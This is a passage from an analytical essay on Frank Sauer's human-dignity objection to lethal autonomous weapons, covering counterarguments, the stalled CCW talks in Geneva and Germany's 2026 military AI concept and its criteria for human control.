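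The same court later considered American drone strikes in Yemen that relied on Ramstein, a US air base in Germany. Ermert reports in *Ramstein landmark ruling* that the court reaffirmed that fundamental rights bind the German state universally, but rejected the claim of three Yemenis because the United States had not systematically violated such rights in its drone war. German law on dignity may therefore apply on a foreign battlefield in principle. But people fly those drones by remote control, so the case did not test Sauer's point about machines.

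### Would machines fight more cleanly?

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known humanitarian case for autonomy. He argues that machines don't panic, overreact or take revenge as soldiers do. A frightened soldier who sees movement in a window may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot has no instinct to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has identified the target. On this view, machines may eventually also tell civilians from combatants better than people can, so wars fought with them would kill fewer people unlawfully.

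Others have extended the case to dignity. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* raises the possibility that precise weapons that kill instantly would spare people the long, degrading deaths that cruder weapons cause.

Sauer replies that the technology can't yet deliver what Arkin promises, though he allows that it might one day. His main answer is that dignity sets a "deontological" limit, meaning one that good results cannot override. If human-controlled weapons would kill ten civilians in some operation and autonomous ones two, Sauer's rule would still require the human-controlled weapons. Eight more civilians would die so that a human could decide about each enemy soldier. Those eight have dignity too, and Sauer does not say how he would justify their deaths to their families. He also weighs risks against military benefits in his overall case, so he should count the lives Arkin hopes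 to save.

Sharkey's more practical reply is that if sensors and software can make a confused battle clearer, an army can give that information to a human commander. This would gain part of the benefit Arkin describes without letting the machine decide, and it resembles Sauer's preferred centaur arrangement. She also notes an old objection by Human Rights Watch that removing people from combat decisions removes compassion along with anger. But neither point addresses the soldier at the window, who may have all the information and still be too frightened to wait.

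### What is wrong with dignity?

Deane-Peter Baker, an Australian-based military ethicist who sat on the iPRAW expert panel with Sauer, set out his doubts in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). He points out that the moral idea of dignity is recent. The great abolitionists and suffragists hardly used the word in this sense, and it became central only with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The idea may also be less persuasive in some cultures. China's written submissions to the Geneva talks contained essentially all the usual objections to autonomous weapons except the dignity objection.

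Baker's main point is that a rule protecting dignity would be hard to enforce. Armies will probably prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous and remote-controlled modes. When such a weapon kills someone, only its operators will know whether it violated the victim's dignity. Baker grants that a hidden wrong is still a wrong, as when a peeping Tom is never caught. But he doubts that armies will obey a rule when outsiders can't see violations of it, because the law of war has lasted by focusing on physical harm and setting requirements that self-interested states can accept.

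Rosert and Sauer cite Baker but answer a different objection. They respond to the charge of vagueness by pointing out that the law already uses proportionality and other imprecise terms. This is a fair reply to people who want a definition first, but it doesn't address the problem of invisible violations. The omission is especially awkward for Sauer, who makes the same point himself about outside inspection.

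### Does an artillery shell respect anyone?

Shells and missiles also have no conception of death, and a gunner firing at map coordinates may never learn who was there. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, calls the moral distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. The philosopher Patrick Lin made the related point in Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) that we don't demand moral reflection from other weapons, and that the people who design and deploy autonomous ones could do this reflection earlier.

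Sauer's argument suggests that the shell is only a tool because a person has already decided to use force against that target, whereas a person launches an autonomous weapon and the machine selects whom to kill. This difference is real, but it doesn't always make the shell more compatible with human dignity. An artillery crew that bombards a wood because enemy troops might be inside knows very little about the people it kills. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon after a tank column in the desert may know a good deal more. If dignity requires someone to consider the particular person who will die, the bombardment doesn't meet that requirement either.

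Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons are against human dignity, but says that other weapons are too, and that war in general may be. She also cites the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who thinks that the dread these weapons cause could violate civilians' dignity, but that remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that advocates of a ban need a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always conflicts with dignity, and that they have struggled to agree on one.

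The objectionable property could be the weapon's lack of consciousness, and *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (Haiden, 2025) recasts the dignity objection this way. But shells and landmines are not conscious either, so the property would have to be a mindless decision, not just a mindless weapon.

Sauer's argument would be stronger if it were limited to weapons that select people as targets. Software that looks for people by face, heat or movement sorts them into those it will attack and those it won't, which a shell does not do. Being selected for attack because one matches a pattern comes close to what Sauer means by a "data point". This narrower argument less clearly covers a weapon that recognises a tank and kills the crew inside, and it doesn't explain why indiscriminate bombardment would be any better for the people under it.

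### The exception for self-defence

Sauer allows an exception to his rule against using autonomous weapons on humans. He returns to the frigate that fires automatically at incoming missiles, and supposes that so many arrive at once that they could overwhelm the ship, possibly with crewed aircraft among them. If the crew relies on autonomous fire to survive and inadvertently endangers a pilot, he thinks this could be acceptable when judged afterwards (*ex post*). But he holds that nobody may weigh lives against each other beforehand and deliberately choose algorithmic killing.

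This concession is humane, but it fits badly with the argument. The pilot is as much a data point to the frigate's software as a soldier on land would be, and the danger to the crew doesn't change that. The 2006 ruling makes the concession harder to defend, since the court did not accept that saving people on the ground justified killing the passengers. Sauer could answer that the passengers were innocent, while the pilot is attacking the ship. But enemy soldiers in general are attackers or potential attackers, so if attacking someone weakens the pilot's claim, step 5 is hard to defend.

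Another possible reply is that the crew kills the pilot "inadvertently", since it means to stop missiles and the death is a side effect. This works if the crew does not know that a crewed aircraft is coming. If the radar shows one and the captain leaves the system on, the death is foreseeable and hard to call inadvertent.

The exception makes most sense as an excuse. The killing remains wrong, but we don't blame sailors who had seconds to save themselves. Sauer's rule survives on this reading. However, the admiralty has to decide in peacetime what the system may shoot at and train crews to use it, and it can't plead desperation for choices it made years earlier.

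### Lessons from earlier campaigns

Rosert and Sauer also recommend the dignity argument because they think it would make a better campaign. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020) compares the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with two efforts that ended in treaties, one against blinding lasers and the other against anti-personnel landmines. It also mentions the campaign against cluster munitions, but not as a full case. Drawing on research into how international norms arise, Rosert and Sauer compare how campaigners presented the issue, how they won over the public and governments, and which forum they chose.

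| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons, as of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | Stop "killer robots" |
| Typical injury | Loss of sight | Loss of limbs | None |
| Legal principle | No unnecessary suffering | Distinction between civilians and combatants | Human control, not yet binding law |
| Leading states | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
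| Outcome | Ban inside the CCW, 1995 | Treaty outside the UN, 1997 | Talks in the CCW |

They find little wrong with the campaign's organisation, which by May 2020 had 160 member groups in 66 countries. The campaign's weak points were its message and its prospects for moving to another forum. "Killer robots" sounds like science fiction, which lets opponents say that the problem lies in the future. The campaign had no photographs of victims like those that had helped the landmine campaign, and autonomous weapons are hard to stigmatise because they may look exactly like remote-controlled ones. Only 30 states backed a ban, too few to make a treaty outside the CCW likely.

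Rosert and Sauer advise campaigners to talk about dignity more than civilian casualties, to demand a duty of human control instead of a ban on a category of weapons, and to press for majority voting in the CCW before leaving it. The last point is a change of emphasis from 2019, when they answered the objection that dignity counts for little in the CCW by saying the process might well move elsewhere.

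The comparison helps show how autonomous weapons differ from mines, but it can't show that a better message would produce a treaty. Both completed campaigns succeeded, so there is no failed campaign to check for missing ingredients. Rosert and Sauer say that their method cannot rank the ingredients or identify a sufficient combination. The laser ban also succeeded with a less concerted campaign than the others. Sauer's 2021 article gives a simpler reason for that success, which is that armies lost little by giving up an exotic weapon, but this is not true of autonomy.

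Their advice on dignity is also in some tension with their theory that a good message is simple, concrete and emotional, because blindness fits that description better than dignity does. But the laser ban is an encouraging precedent for them because it protects soldiers and came before the weapons were in use on the battlefield. Campaigners are still working on such choices, and *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, offers them strategies on messaging, partnerships and targets for what it calls "challenging times".

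### What the public thought

Rosert and Sauer believe that dignity would work as a message because people react viscerally to these weapons. Sauer cites figures from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which put worldwide opposition at 56 per cent in 2016 and 61 per cent in 2018. The campaign commissioned the later survey from the polling company Ipsos. Opposition stood at 52 per cent in the United States, 59 per cent in China and 60 per cent in Russia. Rosert and Sauer also cite a 2018 YouGov poll in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI.

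According to Sauer, respondents objected mainly because they felt that delegating such decisions crosses a moral line, and less because of legal worries or fear of escalation. Many people therefore seem to share his intuition, though they might not call it dignity or hold to it if autonomous weapons saved civilian lives. He also quotes Sharkey's concession that an appeal to dignity could help a campaign. This was limited praise, since she thinks the phrase can rally people even when nobody is sure what it means. All these surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so they measure opinion before automated targeting became part of a major war in Europe.

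## How he wants autonomy regulated, in Geneva and in Germany

In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, Sauer (2016) called for states to ban autonomous weapons. He argued that nobody had such weapons yet, so a verifiable ban would stop the arms race at its start and benefit every country. He said nobody had them because he then classed air defences like Phalanx as "automatic" precursors. After he gave up that distinction, a ban on the whole category would have outlawed weapons that armed forces already relied on, unless the treaty exempted them.

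In his 2021 article, written mostly in 2020, Sauer instead asks for "regulation," by which he means a legally binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

A ban would forbid a kind of weapon, while a positive duty would require states to do certain things whenever they use force, whatever the weapon. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to prohibit development and production as well as use, so a state could break the ban by building a weapon it never used.

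Two of Sauer's cases show how a ban on autonomous weapons differs from a duty of meaningful human control. A ban without exemptions would forbid the frigate's automatic defences, while the duty allows them because the crew decides when they run and what they may shoot at. The duty also rules out an operator approving a machine's targets every second without understanding them, which a ban would not cover because a person still presses the button.

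In 2016 Sauer called a ban and human control "two sides of the same coin". In 2021 he allowed that one might still see them that way, but said they were different ways of approaching the problem.

### Slow talks in Geneva

The CCW talks were informal until the GGE took over in 2017. Member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Sauer knew the forum's record when he called for a ban. Its talks on cluster munitions had failed in 2011, three years after other states had made their own treaty outside the UN. He listed four ways in which the talks on autonomous weapons might end:

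1. a binding ban that includes the major military powers
2. restrictions short of a ban, for example a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only equipment
3. a non-binding agreement on best practices
4. no result, perhaps with one leading country fielding the weapons and others following

In November 2019 the member states adopted a list of eleven guiding principles, the main product of the early years. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Sauer counts five of the eleven as legal and notes that none refers to ethics. The German Foreign Office praised the list as a "politically binding regulation", while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought such principles redundant.

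Sauer gives two reasons for the slow progress. Diplomats were used to defining and counting hardware and had to find new language for how people and machines divide the tasks in an attack. Armed forces also expect far more from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers or landmines. The United States wanted to keep exploring lawful uses, India saw a chance to catch up with richer militaries, and Russia held that existing law was enough. Older arms control treaties were collapsing at the same time. Sauer expected no breakthrough soon with Trump, Xi and Putin in power.

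He nevertheless proposed three steps. States would first agree on the principle that people must keep control over weapons, and on describing autonomy by function. They would then use the GGE to share case studies of particular weapons and situations. Finally, they would write his graded rules, which require different levels of control in different situations.

These steps deal well with the problem of language but do little about the problem of military interest. Studying a frigate will not stop a government from wanting faster weapons. Sauer's answer was public pressure, and he relied on polls showing that most people reject autonomous weapons. Judging by the talks since then, this pressure influenced many governments but not those with the most to give up.

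### Soft law, or less

Sauer doubted that even all three steps would produce more than "soft law", such as a political declaration or a catalogue of best practices. He also thought the Geneva process might break down completely.

The GGE finished its mandate with a non-binding text. Fersen (2026) reports in *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* that the CCW's 128 member states agreed on it by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The United States and Russia had pressed for softer wording into the night. Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters that the last hours had considerably diluted three years of work. She said the definition of an autonomous weapon and the safeguards for civilians had both become weaker.

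On human control, Washington wanted flexibility in how people exercise their judgement, which is the question Sauer's third step was supposed to settle. His first step has gone better. Wiegold (2026) reports in *UN und Rotes Kreuz dringen auf Regeln für autonome Waffensysteme* that the experts' debate has made context-dependent human control an important element of any rules. Specialists now use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the Pentagon's preferred word, "judgement", with the campaigners' preferred word, "control".

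In August 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, appealed to states to open formal negotiations at the CCW's Review Conference in November, but the states did not. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states instead promised to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open. The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and then recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

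Sauer's forecast of "soft law or breakdown" has held up, though it ruled out little besides a treaty. His account of the causes was bolder and also looks right. Governments have since found much of the common language they lacked, and the two powers that resisted a treaty then still do.

He did not foresee how far the other states would move. In 2020, about thirty countries wanted to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. Halfway through the Review Conference, 98 states supported one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all of them belong to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its members.

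A treaty outside the CCW therefore looks more feasible than it did when Rosert and Sauer thought it had too few supporters. Sauer had suggested in 2016 that like-minded states could continue by other means if the CCW failed. Such a treaty would address his concern about human dignity better than his concern about accidental escalation. If killing by algorithm violates human dignity, every country that gives it up prevents some wrongs, whatever Russia does. But the danger of accidental escalation comes mostly from a few heavily armed rivals, so a treaty without them would leave most of that danger in place.

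### A directive for Germany

Countries can adopt national rules without Russia's consent. In 2016 Sauer urged countries, particularly members of the European Union, to prohibit autonomous weapons at home. By 2022 he was asking for something more like a manual than a ban. He and Vanessa Vohs published an article titled "Germany Needs a National Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems".

In "Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen" ("Three theses on the national regulation of autonomy in weapon systems", 2023), Sauer complained that Germany still had no up-to-date, binding and official strategy for using autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was already revising its 2012 directive, and France had adopted an ethics commission's report as its guideline. He thought the lack of a strategy also made it harder for the government to talk to its critics in civil society.

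He wrote about mines in a 2024 article on weapon autonomy and "counter-mobility", the military term for obstructing an enemy's movements. Mines are a difficult case for any theory of human control because no one makes a decision at the moment one explodes.

The Defence Ministry (BMVg) has since written its own rules in its AI concept (KI-Konzeption), *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The concept took effect on 9 April 2026 and covers everything from office software to weapons. It commits the Bundeswehr to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over the use of force, as Germany had already promised in a declaration in Paris in February 2025.

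The next sentence, which is the most disputed, distinguishes human control from human interaction. A person is to take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires this. The ministry expects to need less interaction in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in cities.

This is very close to Sauer's comparison of the frigate and the tank. The ministry also lists conditions for control. People must:

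- have proper training and understand how the weapon works and reacts to its surroundings
- set its rules of engagement and be able to monitor its reliability
- fix the aim, types of target, duration and area of each mission
- test and certify the weapon, and review its legality
- take responsibility for the decision to use it, within a human chain of command

Most of this would satisfy Sauer's 2021 scheme, and the limits on each mission are almost the same variables he proposed. But the ministry's list omits one of the three conditions in his 2024 study for the Metis Institute, that operators be able to step in at any time if necessary. That is a strange omission for a weapon that might misread a scene, but the list is explicitly incomplete, so the ministry may still require this ability.

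The ministry's definition of LAWS is a bigger problem because it covers only weapons that are intended primarily to use lethal force against people and that also perceive, assess, decide, act rationally and learn without any human influence or control. Harpy falls outside the definition because it attacks radars, as does a weapon that targets people but does not learn. Germany says it supports international efforts to regulate or outlaw LAWS, but under this definition it could support a total ban without giving anything up. Sauer criticised Britain's old definition on much the same grounds, because it described a machine that nobody had.

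### "Bye bye, human in the loop"

Sauer welcomed new German rules twice in July 2026. The Metis Institute's publication list includes his 15 July article, whose title translates as "Finally: Proper Rules for Dealing with Weapon Autonomy". The next day he and Vohs published "Bye bye, human in the loop: (Finally) new rules for weapon autonomy".

It is less clear which rules Sauer was welcoming. He may have meant the AI concept or a related set of ministry guidelines. Wiegold's blog indicates that the concept was in force by then but that its public version appeared only in August. Sauer was evidently relieved that Germany has rules at last, but we can't tell from this whether he approves of every clause in the concept.

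Sauer changed his mind about the kind of law he wants before 2021, but he has probably not changed his view on the human in the loop. His frigate example and the 2024 study already allowed a machine to fire by itself under human control, and a rule that separates control from interaction applies that view.

In 2016 Sauer criticised the Pentagon for demanding only "appropriate" levels of human judgement, because someone might decide that the appropriate level was none. He would now have to answer the same objection himself, since "context-appropriate" control is open to the same abuse. He proposes to prevent this by fixing in advance what each context requires, but the German concept does so only in outline.

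### Rescue under fire

*Autonome Waffen*, Eckert's (2026) investigation for the German newsroom Correctiv, quotes a September 2026 reply in which the ministry gives two examples of what it would allow. In one, a ship's defences fight off missiles, drones or attack boats by themselves once a human has released them. In the other, a weapon lays down suppressive fire on enemy positions, without further human interaction, to rescue isolated soldiers.

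Even the ministry's ship goes a little further than Sauer's frigate, which he described as built to shoot only at anti-ship missiles. The ministry says in advance that attack boats, which may have crews, are a legitimate target for the machine. Sauer accepted that automatic fire might endanger a pilot during a desperate defence, but only as something to excuse afterwards.

The suppressive fire is harder to reconcile with his view. It is meant to keep enemy soldiers from shooting or moving, and it may kill some of them. Sauer has a rule against using autonomous weapons on people, and his exception to it does not apply if someone has weighed lives against each other beforehand. A ministry that plans for this kind of rescue has already weighed its own soldiers' lives against those of the enemy.

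Under Sauer's rule, much depends on whether a human or the machine picks the position to fire at. Suppose an officer sees muzzle flashes from a tree line, marks 200 metres of it on a map and orders a gun to keep firing there for five minutes. A human has selected the target, so by Sauer's definition the gun is not an autonomous weapon, even if it aims and reloads automatically, and it is no worse than ordinary artillery. Now suppose the officer only tells the system to cover the trapped soldiers, and the software looks for enemy positions and decides which to shell. Sauer's rule forbids this because the machine is selecting people as targets.

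The ministry's example fits either version. When asked which steps of an attack a human must decide, its spokeswoman said that this could not be settled in general terms. Sauer wrote his July articles two months before this exchange, so he was not endorsing it. He has given up his rule about people if he accepts the second version, and he should still object to the ministry's position if he accepts only the first.

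### The critics and the criteria

Eckert contrasts the concept with a government statement from 2020, under which humans had to decide on, control and answer for each use of weapons. The spokeswoman still says that the decision to use force remains with humans. The wording has hardly changed, but "the decision" can now mean one person's order at the start of a mission. Eckert also reports that Germany argued in Geneva that permanent direct human control is unnecessary. Sauer agrees, unlike the critics.

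Fersen wants humans alone to control every step in the use of military force. Sauer rejects this because, taken literally, it would require switching off the air defences that protect soldiers from incoming shells. Rohrbach (2026), in *Maschine am Abzug*, raises the more pressing concern that AI already proposes which people to kill. Rohrbach saw the November conference as perhaps the last chance to prohibit automated killing. Sauer's standard does address such target lists, because a hurried approval is not meaningful control, but the German concept would do so only if applied strictly.

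Marxsen (2026) takes a middle position in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*. He thinks the idea of human control still needs to be defined more clearly, and that Germany should therefore press hard for international rules.

The German parliament's research service tried to supply some of those contours. A member of parliament had asked when a person's part in a decision amounts to control that is effective and legally sufficient. The answer, dated 6 November, is the Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026). It sets out five criteria:

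1. information about the system and an understanding of it
2. predictability
3. monitoring, with the possibility of stepping in
4. effective means of intervention
5. clear attribution of responsibility

These are nearly Sauer's conditions from 2024, except that two of the five concern intervention. The study also defines autonomous weapons more broadly than the ministry does, as weapons that, once activated, search for, select and attack targets without a human directing or confirming each attack. Such weapons are not illegal in themselves. Commanders can make some of the required legal judgements beforehand, but the researchers see ethical and legal difficulties with judgements that depend on the situation at the time.

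They also describe a two-tier approach to a treaty, citing the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or aimed directly at people, and restrict all others by target, area, duration and scale. This nearly combines Sauer's two proposals, with a ban where he sees a violation of dignity and graded control everywhere else. The two-tier approach would also rule out the second version of the rescue.

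The study separately covers swarms and weapons that lose their data link, the cases where the criteria are hardest to meet. Autonomy lets a drone keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio, but nobody can call it back once it has stopped receiving. The ministry's limits on area, duration and target would still apply, and they might be enough over open sea. Over a town, where a street can fill with people after the link is lost, Sauer's own condition that an operator can step in would rule out using the drone.
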